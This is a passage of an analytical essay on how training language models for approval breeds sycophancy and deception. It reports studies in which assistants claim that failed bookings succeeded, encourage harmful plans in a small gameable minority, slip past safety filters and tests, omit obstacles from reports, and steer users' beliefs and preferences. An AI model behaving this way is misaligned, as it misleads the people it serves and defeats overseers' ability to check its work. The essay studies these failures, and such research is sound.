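In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that compete for an audience's favour with sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. They used Qwen and Llama, two open models with about 8 billion parameters each. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom chose one of the messages. El and Zou trained the model on the message the majority chose. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of each message.

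El and Zou's headline figures set gains in success beside increases in harmful content:

| Setting | Reported gain | Reported increase in harm | Share of messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, 14.0% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | 4.9% | Disinformation, 22.3% | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Elections | 4.9% | Populist rhetoric, 12.5% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Social media | 7.5% | Disinformation, 188.6% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
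| Social media | 7.5% | Encouraging harmful behaviour, 16.3% | 1.60% → 1.86% |

Each gain is the amount by which the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeds 50%, so "6.3% more sales" means the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of comparisons. The sales and election rows combine different training runs. The 6.3% gain came from training Llama on choices alone, which increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing came from the version that also predicted people's thoughts. In the election rows, the gain came from Llama and the harms from Qwen.

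The sales figure is particularly fragile. An increase from 2.28% to 2.60% is about three more misleading pitches among 1,024 products. El and Zou had GPT-4o check the pitches in three runs, and in two of them the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The social media result is much larger, but it holds only for Qwen. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell by 28.9% with the same method. When El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by demographics such as age and income, deceptive marketing and populism again rose on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

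Even if the three extra sales pitches flagged as deceptive had won every comparison, they would have added less than half a point to the win rate, so nearly all of the gain must have come from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag. Some of these may have been subtly misleading, but others were presumably better written. In this experiment, dishonesty seems to be more a side effect of training for appeal than the main reason the pitches appealed.

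El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience, so the simulation predicted people's preferences well for sales. El and Zou did not test whether the descriptions gave people false beliefs about the products.

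### Indifference to the truth

The shopping advisor that Liang and colleagues studied in *Machine Bullshit* learned to claim features that products lacked, although its measured beliefs about the products changed much less. They call this bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech intended to influence people without regard for whether it is true. It differs from lying because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to contradict it.

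Their measure of indifference is

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the probability the model gives a statement and whether it then asserts the statement. Suppose an advisor is 90% confident that half the products have a feature and 10% confident that the other half do. If it says "yes" for exactly the first half, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also says "yes" for four-fifths of the second half, r falls to a third and the index rises to 0.67. An advisor that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would score 0 as well, because its claims would still depend entirely on its beliefs.

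Training on immediate satisfaction raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues also had an AI judge look for four kinds of misleading language. In the shopping task, empty rhetoric increased by 39.8%, vague qualifiers such as "many experts say" by 26.8%, unsupported claims by 55.6%, and paltering (literally true statements that mislead) by 57.8%. Outside shopping, on 2,400 scenarios covering many other kinds of assistant, the increases were only about 8–10%.

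These kinds of language differ greatly in how much harm they do. After training, empty rhetoric and vague qualifiers were not associated with any significant loss to the customer. An unsupported claim was associated with a loss of 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, and paltering with an even larger loss. An engineer who looks only for flowery or evasive answers would therefore miss the most harmful ones.

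Human raters also agreed only slightly more than chance on which answers were misleading, scoring 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the human majority 70–90% of the time, so its counts are rough. The low agreement among raters suggests that a developer would struggle to train this behaviour away by asking people to mark misleading answers.

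In commercial and open models that Liang and colleagues had not trained, having the model reason step by step before answering increased paltering and empty rhetoric. Giving the model a role that required it to serve both the user and a company increased all four kinds of misleading language. Instructions and conflicting duties can therefore produce the same behaviour without any training on approval.

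### The failed booking

An advisor that carries out part of a task has more opportunities to hide bad news. Training on approval can favour hiding an error that the operator can't see, according to the theory of partial observation described earlier.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues observed this in a simulated booking service. An assistant tried to book something such as a flight, the booking tool failed, and the user saw only what the assistant wrote. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, played the assistant, and another copy played the user and gave feedback. In each round, Williams and colleagues trained the assistant on its best- and worst-rated conversations and then collected new ones.

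The assistant stopped admitting the error and often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In some other conversations it discouraged the user from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In others it kept asking for details as though no error had occurred.

Williams and colleagues built three other settings. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the assistant learned to leave out the risks. In the last, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the assistant learned to agree with even the most extreme ones. The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, except for some where the user was unsure, but harmful behaviour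 appeared within a few rounds of training.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting with uncertain users is the least realistic. They arranged for users who took the harmful action to have a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. Someone who tries smoking on a chatbot's advice may enjoy the first cigarette, but a theft or a binge could go wrong immediately.

### Misleading two users in a hundred

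Most people would not approve of a therapy chatbot that encouraged drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval, and the others gave good ratings to good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

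The model is rewarded for each user's reaction to their own conversation, so treating one user well doesn't reduce the reward for misleading another. Suppose 98% of users give good advice a 1 and harmful advice a 0, and the other 2%, who are gameable, do the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns an average reward of 0.98, giving everyone harmful advice earns 0.02, and matching the advice to the user earns 1. If fewer users were gameable, the model would have fewer examples of them to learn from, but matching would still earn the most.

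A developer could easily miss this behaviour. If 2% of users are gameable, a test with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including none of them. Williams and colleagues trained a model with that share of gameable users, and it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Paid evaluators offer some protection because the model usually has no information about who will rate an answer and can exploit only weaknesses that many evaluators share, whereas users reveal much more about themselves.

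### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent these behaviours. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harm, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

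The second safeguard used GPT-4o mini to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training, regardless of the user's rating. This often reduced the harmful behaviour, though none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking service, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, which GPT-4o mini was less likely to flag as harmful.

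An imperfect detector for agreement has the same weakness, as calculated earlier. But missed cases were only part of the problem, because in the therapy and political settings the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations and the model still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that remained. A filter can therefore classify individual conversations accurately and still let through a pattern that the model extends.

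Neither result is good for someone trying to book a trip. A user who believes a false confirmation will find out by the time they reach the airport and can complain, but a user the assistant has talked out of the trip may never learn that the booking tool failed.

### Obstacles missing from a report

Recent commercial models also leave out bad news. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. Additional instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

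To the operator, such an omission looks much like the hidden booking error, since a report that leaves out the missing file makes the work seem more complete than it is. But nobody has established that training on approval caused the omission. Other training pressures could also cause it. For example, OpenAI advertises both models as needing fewer output tokens, and a model that has learned to write less might leave out an obstacle along with other details. The success of added instructions doesn't identify the cause, because instructions can suppress a habit whatever produced it.

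Test results may also understate the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time. If the model reports obstacles more carefully when it recognises a test, operators will encounter more omissions than the tests predict.

### Which results involved real people

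The strongest objection to much of this research is that simulated users supplied the approval. A language model instructed to reward bad advice will do so, and training on its ratings then shows what such feedback would teach, without showing how often people give it. The studies differ in how far they depend on simulation:

| Experiment | Source of the training reward | What real people did |
|---|---|---|
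| Wen and colleagues, questions | Human judgments or votes | Accepted more wrong answers |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | Simulated evaluator | Accepted more wrong programs |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | People's changes of opinion | Changed their opinions more |
| El and Zou | Simulated audience | Preferred the trained model's sales pitches |
| Liang and colleagues, misleading language | Simulated customers | Labelled answers as misleading or not |
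| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Took no part |

Only the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues follows the whole process from training on human approval to people accepting more wrong answers. It used one small model and 35 evaluators. The study of 200 shoppers described earlier adds some support, since its advisor had learned from simulated satisfaction and then misled real people. The evidence that training teaches models to target a vulnerable minority so far comes only from simulations. Williams and colleagues plausibly argue that their result needs just a few users who reward harmful answers. But the model must also recognise those users from real conversations, which is harder than recognising them from descriptions written for the experiment.

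Most of the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in the Gemma-2 family, up to 27 billion parameters. It isn't obvious which way size would change the results. A more capable advisor can more easily improve its ratings by being right, so it has less need to mislead anyone. But it can also argue better for a wrong answer, and people will ask it harder questions and be less able to check the answers. In the earlier example, both effects would bring the engineer's acceptance rates for sound and unsound advice closer together, reducing the reward for being right.

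A language model doesn't need intentions to mislead people, because training makes highly rated answers more common either way. Williams and colleagues examined the reasoning that their therapy chatbot wrote before replying to users. It sometimes described manipulating the user, but it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at an answer.

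Whether a model represents its own answers as deceptive matters to a developer who hopes to detect deception from its internal activity. Wen and colleagues tested a detector of this kind that had scored 99.3% at recognising flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, where guessing would score 50%. The detector did little better than guessing on programs that had become misleading through RLHF.

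## What repeated advice does to the operator

The engineer who asked about pumps may return next month with a question about valves. By then, the advisor's earlier answers may have changed what the engineer believes about N, wants from a supplier, or asks the advisor to do. These changes can affect how the engineer rates the next answer, so an advisor's answers can alter the standard people use to judge its later ones.

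### Beliefs that feed on agreement

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a long conversation about a claim that is either true or false. In each round, the user voices an opinion in proportion to their current belief, so someone who is 70% sure of the claim asserts it 70% of the time. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and mentions one. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. An impartial chatbot picks a piece of evidence at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.

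To apply their numbers to the pumps, suppose N's pumps are unreliable, but the engineer starts out 50% sure that they are reliable. A customer's report would be favourable 60% of the time if the pumps were reliable and 40% if they weren't. One favourable report therefore multiplies the odds of reliability by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which raises the engineer's confidence from 50% to 60%. A second raises it to 69% and a third to 77%. An unfavourable report divides the odds by 1.5. The engineer becomes 99% sure once favourable reports outnumber unfavourable ones by 12.

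The engineer calculated correctly but assumed that the advisor picked each report at random. Suppose the advisor never lies but always picks whichever of two reports better suits the engineer's stated view. When the engineer speaks well of N, the advisor delivers a favourable report unless both are unfavourable, which is 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. When the engineer doubts N, it delivers a favourable report only if both are favourable, which is 16% of the time. At 50% confidence, the average is 40%, the same as for an impartial advisor. But a more confident engineer speaks well of N more often, and above about 71% confidence most of the reports are favourable. There is about a 9% chance that the first three reports are all favourable, which is enough to raise the engineer's confidence past that point.

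Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became 99% sure of the falsehood. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot. Half did with a chatbot that was always sycophantic and free to invent evidence, because the first opinion the user voiced decided the outcome. A chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of its answers still misled significantly more users than the impartial one. A chatbot that invented evidence at random misled fewer users than a sycophantic one, so fitting the evidence to the user's opinion does harm beyond that of the false statements. A sycophantic chatbot restricted to facts also misled fewer users, but still more than the impartial one.

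### If the operator knows about the bias

An engineer who knew that the advisor always picked the most welcome true report could correct for it. After the engineer speaks well of N, the advisor has an 84% chance of giving a favourable report if the pumps are reliable and a 64% chance if they aren't. A favourable report should therefore multiply the odds that the pumps are reliable by only 1.31, which raises the engineer's estimate from 50% to 57% instead of 60%. An unfavourable report means that the advisor had no favourable true report to give, so it should lower the estimate from 50% to 31% instead of 40%.

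In a second set of simulations, users knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its answers but had to work out how often it did so. Far fewer became sure of the falsehood. The share who did was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10–50% of answers were sycophantic, but it fell when sycophantic answers were more frequent because users noticed the pattern. A chatbot restricted to true facts misled these users more often than one that could invent evidence. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truths are harder for users to detect.

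The title's claim about ideal Bayesians needs qualification, because the users who were often misled reasoned perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot. For someone who starts at even odds and has the right assumptions, Bayes' rule limits the chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood to 1 in 99. For the informed users, this limit applies to the average over all the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. The simulations therefore suggest that a warning helps a great deal if people understand exactly how the advisor selects its evidence.

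Real operators know much less than that. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who developed outlandish beliefs in long chatbot conversations. Both carried on even after they came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines real conversations of this kind and finds that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user. Flattery was therefore common in these conversations, but the logs don't show how often it leads anyone into a delusion.

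### More confidence without more knowledge

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider an advisor that produces examples as though the user's hypothesis were true. If h is a hypothesis, d₀ is what the user already knew and d₁ is the advisor's example, they prove that

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀).

The average covers the hypotheses that users might state and the examples they might then receive. Suppose 100 engineers are each 40% sure that N's pumps are reliable. After a long series of such examples, about 40 of them will be nearly certain that the pumps are reliable and about 60 will be nearly certain that they aren't. The average is still 40% whether or not the pumps are reliable, so the group has learned nothing even though every engineer feels better informed.

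They tested this on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Each participant saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then supplied two more sequences, one at a time, and the participant guessed again after each. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Someone with that guess learns little from 8-10-12 but a lot from 2-8-14, which doesn't increase by 2.

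| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The chatbot with no special instructions had about the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. People using another version, which was told to praise their thinking but given no instructions on choosing sequences, had a discovery rate of 11.8%. So in this task the choice of examples seems to matter more than the compliments. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences was not statistically significant, though the difference in confidence was. People who saw random sequences were the most likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating, which makes their large fall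 in confidence less certain.

Participants had no stake in the answer, and the median participant finished in about five minutes. An engineer has other sources of information and will eventually see bad pumps stop on the factory floor. But the experiment shows that an advisor can raise confidence without saying anything false, since every sequence the confirming version was told to supply fitted the true rule.

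### Wants that advice can change

People can correct a false belief about N by looking at the pumps, but a change in what the engineer wants from a pump is harder to call an error. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies systems that can change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. In its framework, a person's state of mind θ determines how they value each action, and the AI's actions can change θ. The person may value the same action differently before and after such a change, so the developer has to decide which valuation counts.

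In their example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would value this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values it at +100 each time. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0. The table gives the scores for five rounds of conspiracy theories under three rules.

| Whose preferences count | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
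| Bob's at the start | 0 | −500 |
| Bob's at each moment | 0 | −100 + 4 × 100 = +300 |
| Bob's at the end | 0 | +500 |

Two of the three rules reward the system for changing Bob. Carroll and colleagues compare the rule that uses his preferences at each moment to recommender systems that maximize clicks over time, and the rule that uses his final preferences to standard RLHF, because evaluators rate an answer after it has affected them. Rating later makes matters worse here because the later Bob approves of everything that was done to him, although it can correct for a belief that turned out to be false.

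Counting only Bob's initial preferences protects him in this case. But if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the developer measured his preferences, the best policy under this rule would be to keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. The rule can also reward a change that the person comes to hate. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

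Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all. The most cautious lets the system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would prefer the result to no action. In Bob's case, this rules out every action. The other rules either allow some undesirable influence or are also very restrictive.

The conspiracy theorist's numbers could also describe someone who hates exercise, is talked into a month of it, and is then glad. Because the mathematics is the same in both cases, it can't justify discounting only the conspiracy theorist's preferences, and the developer has to judge which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system's effect on people is known, but for real advisors it isn't.

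### Requests that are easier to satisfy

An advisor could also do better by changing the request. Yudkowsky (2016), in *User maximization*, considers an AI that chooses its policy to maximize the probability that the user's instructions are carried out. If the instructions are a variable inside the quantity being maximized, the AI has a reason to get the user to give easier ones. In symbols, let π be the advisor's policy, i₀ the original request, and I(π) the request that the operator ends up making under that policy. The two possible targets are

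P(I(π) is carried out | π) and P(i₀ is carried out | π).

Suppose the engineer asks for pumps that will run for five years without a breakdown, and the advisor has a 60% chance of finding them. It has a 95% chance of finding pumps that can arrive by the end of the month. The advisor could first argue that quick delivery matters most, and persuade the engineer half the time. Its chance of finding what the engineer then asks for would rise from 60% to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 77.5%. But if the quickly delivered pumps have only a 20% chance of running for five years without a breakdown, the chance of fulfilling the original request would fall from 60% to 40%.

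In a companion entry, *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky argues more generally that an AI has a reason to influence its users whenever its goal depends on steps that involve them. These entries are arguments about what a target rewards, and they don't show that any system behaves this way. Nobody gives a chat assistant the formula above, but a satisfaction rating has a similar structure, because people compare what they got with what they want when they rate it.

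*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal version, in which a system learns its goal while already pursuing it. For example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, but can ask only one parent. Banking would bring the child a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother would recommend banking and the father medicine, the child gets the larger reward by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable, because the learner can influence which goal it learns. If the parents were certain to agree, the child could learn their recommendation but couldn't change it by choosing whom to ask.

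An advisor's clarifying questions could be riggable too. "How soon do you need them?" may reveal a deadline the engineer forgot to mention, or it may make delivery time seem more important than it is. An advisor rewarded for satisfying the final request gains from either effect.

### Rewarding one answer or many

Whether training rewards an advisor for changing the operator depends partly on how many later ratings count toward the reward. Suppose a plain answer always gets a rating of 0.7. The advisor could instead use one conversation to lower the engineer's standards, which gets only 0.5 but raises every later rating to 0.8. If training rewards each answer separately, it favours the plain answer. Over ten conversations, plain answers total 7.0, while lowering the engineer's standards in the first totals 0.5 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.7. Training on the total therefore favours lowering the engineer's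 standards, even though the engineer disliked the first step.

A longer horizon can also discourage bad advice. Suppose flattery scores 0.9 today but makes the engineer trust the advisor less, so that later answers score 0.6. Training on single answers favours flattery, but over ten conversations it totals only 6.3. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about clickbait, which raises engagement immediately but reduces trust later. They note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

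Training on single answers therefore rewards whatever improves the operator's reaction to the present answer, including flattery, but doesn't reward making the operator easier to please next month. Training on whole conversations also rewards changes in the operator that raise approval before the conversation ends. Training on return visits rewards changes that bring the operator back, whether because the advice is good or because the operator has become dependent on it.

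OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company looks at whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful, and cares less about time spent. It doesn't state that return visits are a training reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on heart emojis that users attach to single answers, and lists a return the next day as another possible signal. The emojis were chosen partly because they correlate with retention, so even a reward for one answer can favour whatever brings people back.

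Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ratings from a single session miss harms that build up over weeks, such as growing reliance on the assistant. They want companies to offer an optional mode trained on later outcomes such as regret and progress toward the user's goals. But if companies measure regret by what users report, training on later outcomes also rewards an advisor for changing what users regret, as it did with Bob.

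### How selection can reward change without planning

Rewarding a model only for immediate results doesn't fully remove the incentive to change people, because developers also choose between versions of a model. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a simple game. In each round, a learner cooperates or defects. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A learner trained only on its current reward should always defect, and ordinary training produced learners that did.

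They then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that always cooperate average 0 per round and those that always defect average −0.5, so a learner that happened to cooperate was likely to be copied. With large populations, cooperation often took over. No learner had planned for the next round, but the outer loop compared scores that already reflected each learner's past choices.

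In this game, cooperation stands for any action that sacrifices reward now to create better conditions later, including harmful ones such as lowering an engineer's standards. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices shifted readers' interests. Adding the outer loop made its predictions more accurate, and the readers' interests changed faster and further. The simulation assumed that recommendations change people, so it can only show that selection increases the effect. Rotating learners between environments, so that none benefited from changes it had caused, largely solved the problem in the game but not in the recommender.

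Meta has used something similar to this outer loop in a commercial product, its social chat characters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them. Reinforcement learning scored only the next reply in a fixed conversation, but the company retrained the model on recent user conversations and tested each new public version for a week on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them when they did.

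A version that made people more eager to chat over the week would do well in such a test, even though no single reply had earned a reward for it. But this may not have happened. The characters also became much better at following instructions, which could explain the gains, and engagement figures don't show whether anyone's beliefs or wants changed. Eight releases also give selection far fewer chances to act than the repeated copying in the game does.

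Retraining on users' choices can narrow what people see and want, even if nothing rewards that narrowing. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse a loop in which users pick their favourite outputs, the developer trains the next model on those picks, and users' tastes drift toward what the model produces. Suppose half of an advisor's answers are reassuring and half are critical, and users pick the reassuring one in 55% of the pairs that contain one of each. If their tastes stay the same, the share of reassuring answers rises to 52.5% after one round of retraining and 73% after ten. The share rises faster if users also come to prefer the kind of answer they see more often.

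Wei and colleagues prove that an output with a large enough early advantage eventually crowds out all the others. Mixing a large enough share of outside data into every round prevents this, and the system then reaches the same final state wherever it started. They assume the drift in taste rather than measuring it in people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looks for signs of such a feedback loop in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and finds that the diversity of concepts fell around the release of new model versions. This is partial support at best, because a new version may also attract different users or different questions.

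Repeated training can also entrench errors in the reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study developers who keep retraining the reward model on the assistant's latest answers. An assistant trained only to maximize its current score learns to give answers that the reward model overrates, and feedback on those answers can reinforce the mistake. Making the assistant's training account for its effect on the next reward model produced better answers in tests with a small Llama model. But their analysis treats the true value of an answer as fixed. If an advisor can also change the people who give the feedback, training it to look further ahead gives it an incentive to do so.

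## Whether operator and advisor still pursue the original request

Repeated advice can change what the engineer believes and wants, but the engineer and the advisor can also stop pursuing the original request without any such change. Suppose the engineer asks for good pumps, the advisor recommends N, the engineer orders them, and the pumps fail. Neither was trying to buy bad pumps. To see what they were pursuing together, we can treat them as one system and judge it by what it brings about.

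### The argument and its premises

A short argument concludes that this composite system sometimes stops pursuing the request:

1. The operator carries out only the answers they accept.
2. Training has selected the advisor's answers for acceptance.
3. On some questions, the answer the operator is most likely to accept isn't the one that would best serve the request.
4. On those questions, the results of the composite system therefore follow acceptance instead of the request.

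The premise that operators carry out only what they accept is nearly true by definition, but rejected advice can still have effects. An engineer who turns down N may remember the price the advisor quoted and use it to bargain with S. The result then depends on more than acceptance, which weakens the argument. An engineer who lets a purchasing program order whatever the advisor recommends has accepted every answer in advance, so the advisor no longer needs to persuade anyone, but nobody is left to stop a bad order.

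The premise about selection conflates the operator who accepts an answer with the person whose approval is used in training. That person may be a paid evaluator who has never met the operator. For Cursor's suggestions, both are programmers. A paid evaluator has no loyalty to supplier N, so training on that person's ratings favours agreement with the engineer only if evaluators like advisors to agree with whoever is asking. The three collections of human comparisons gave mixed evidence on this.

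Acceptance is also rarely the whole reward. Suppose the reward for the pump advice is a weighted average of the chance of acceptance and a correctness score, which is 1 for recommending S and 0 for recommending N. If acceptance has weight w, a flattering recommendation of N gets 0.95w and a well-argued recommendation of S gets 0.80w + (1 − w). N gets the higher reward only if w is above about 0.87, so a correctness weight of more than about 0.13 would favor S. But nobody can compute the correctness score when the advisor answers, so on questions like this one, the advisor has to rely on habits of accuracy it learned from questions that a program could check.

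There is good evidence that acceptance and outcome diverge on some questions, as they did for the shoppers in the hindsight study and the evaluators who accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. How often this happens depends largely on what operators know, and the argument doesn't apply to an engineer who has seen N's failure records.

The conclusion is also too strong if "follow" means that acceptance alone determines the results. In the earlier example at β = 1, the trained advisor still corrected the engineer's false belief 46% of the time. A safer conclusion is that results lean toward acceptance where acceptance and the request diverge, and lean further as optimization gets stronger. This conclusion is only about results, so people who accept the argument can still disagree about whose goal, if anyone's, the composite system is now pursuing.

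### The operator still decides

One view is that the goals remain the human's, because the human chose the question and can reject the answer. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a well-known version of this view in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that the group had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. A tool AI calculates which action would maximize some quantity P, then summarizes the calculation for the user, including the action's likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would yield a high P. An agent AI does the same calculation and executes the action.

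*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces Karnofsky's main example, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but only displays them. On this view, an advisor that recommends N is like a map showing a bad route. People also take advice from salespeople who earn a commission, and nobody concludes that the customer now aims to pay commissions. The engineer can ask for alternatives, consult a competitor's advisor or call a factory that uses N's pumps.

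Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, treating the proposal as a kind of planning oracle. According to *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, two of his points were that a tool AI is not trivial to build and that it is not obvious people should or will develop advanced AI this way. The second point has held up fairly well. Karnofsky thought tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, but coding assistants such as Codex now carry out whole tasks. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also lists problems that remain with an AI that only answers questions. One is that its answers might steer users toward easy and useless questions, which is close to the worry about user maximization.

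Approval training raises a different problem for the tool view because it changes the quantity P. In Google Maps, P is something like a short travel time, which the driver asked for and can check within the hour. For an advisor trained on approval, P is closer to the operator's predicted approval. The safeguards in Karnofsky's definition then lose much of their value, because the runners-up are also answers that people tend to like. If the advisor displayed scores of 0.95 for N and 0.80 for S, they would only show how likely the engineer was to approve each option.

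Karnofsky's distinction still matters because an engineer who can refuse can avoid a bad purchase that an agent would have made. But refusing helps only if the engineer can spot a bad answer, and the comparison with a salesperson assumes that the customer knows about the commission.

### The right to decide and actual control

Another view is that some control has moved to the advisor even though the engineer still signs the order. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) describes how this happens in firms. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, which tends to go to whoever has the information. A boss who knows which project is best picks it, but one who doesn't know will approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes if the boss trusts the subordinate enough.

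In their model, the boss learns which project is best with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If only the subordinate knows, the subordinate's proposal goes through. If neither knows, they do nothing, because a project picked at random could be disastrous. The subordinate therefore determines the choice with probability

(1 − E) × e.

Suppose the engineer would find the best supplier without help 20% of the time, and the advisor knows it 90% of the time. The engineer has formal authority over every purchase, but only 20% of purchases are based on the engineer's own knowledge, while 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% are based on the advisor's proposal. In the remaining 8% of cases, neither knows the best supplier and the factory buys nothing. If the engineer did enough research to find the best supplier alone 40% of the time, the advisor's share would fall to 54%.

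Giving up control in this way can be sensible. If the best supplier is worth 10 and the advisor's choices are worth 7 on average, the engineer expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.72 × 7 = 7.0 from approving the advisor's proposals and only 2.0 from ignoring them. If the advisor's choices are worth −6 on average, the expected value of approving them falls to −2.3. The engineer therefore needs to know how closely the advisor's choices match the request. Training on approval can hide this by making unsound recommendations as convincing as sound ones.

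In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate has a favourite project and gets it approved because the boss is uninformed. An approval-trained advisor, however, may have no favourite supplier. If the engineer arrives with a firm opinion, the advisor tends to agree, which leaves the choice with the engineer. The model therefore fits best when the engineer has no opinion and depends on the advisor for one.

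Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI systems may come to cause more and more of what people do while people still feel that they are deciding. They write that an AI's advice helps shape human judgment, yet most proposals for safe AI treat that judgment as a standard that nothing else influences. In their simulations, even truthful advice without coercion could drastically change the simulated person's values, although its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. They conclude that, besides doing what people intend, an AI should have the separate goal of protecting people's long-term ability to control their lives.

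The simulated people in that study were simple learning programs, so the result shows a possible mechanism, not how often it occurs. The argument is also incomplete without a way to tell loss of control from ordinary learning, because a good textbook on pumps changes the engineer's intentions too. Mitelut and colleagues think that AI systems, not people, will increasingly have to judge whether people are keeping control, which would give the engineer one more answer to accept without being able to check it.

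### Advice that returns the operator's own opinion

A more modest view is that approval training distorts advice without giving the composite system a new goal. The engineer wanted to buy from N before asking the advisor, which only encouraged the purchase by saying that N was a good choice.

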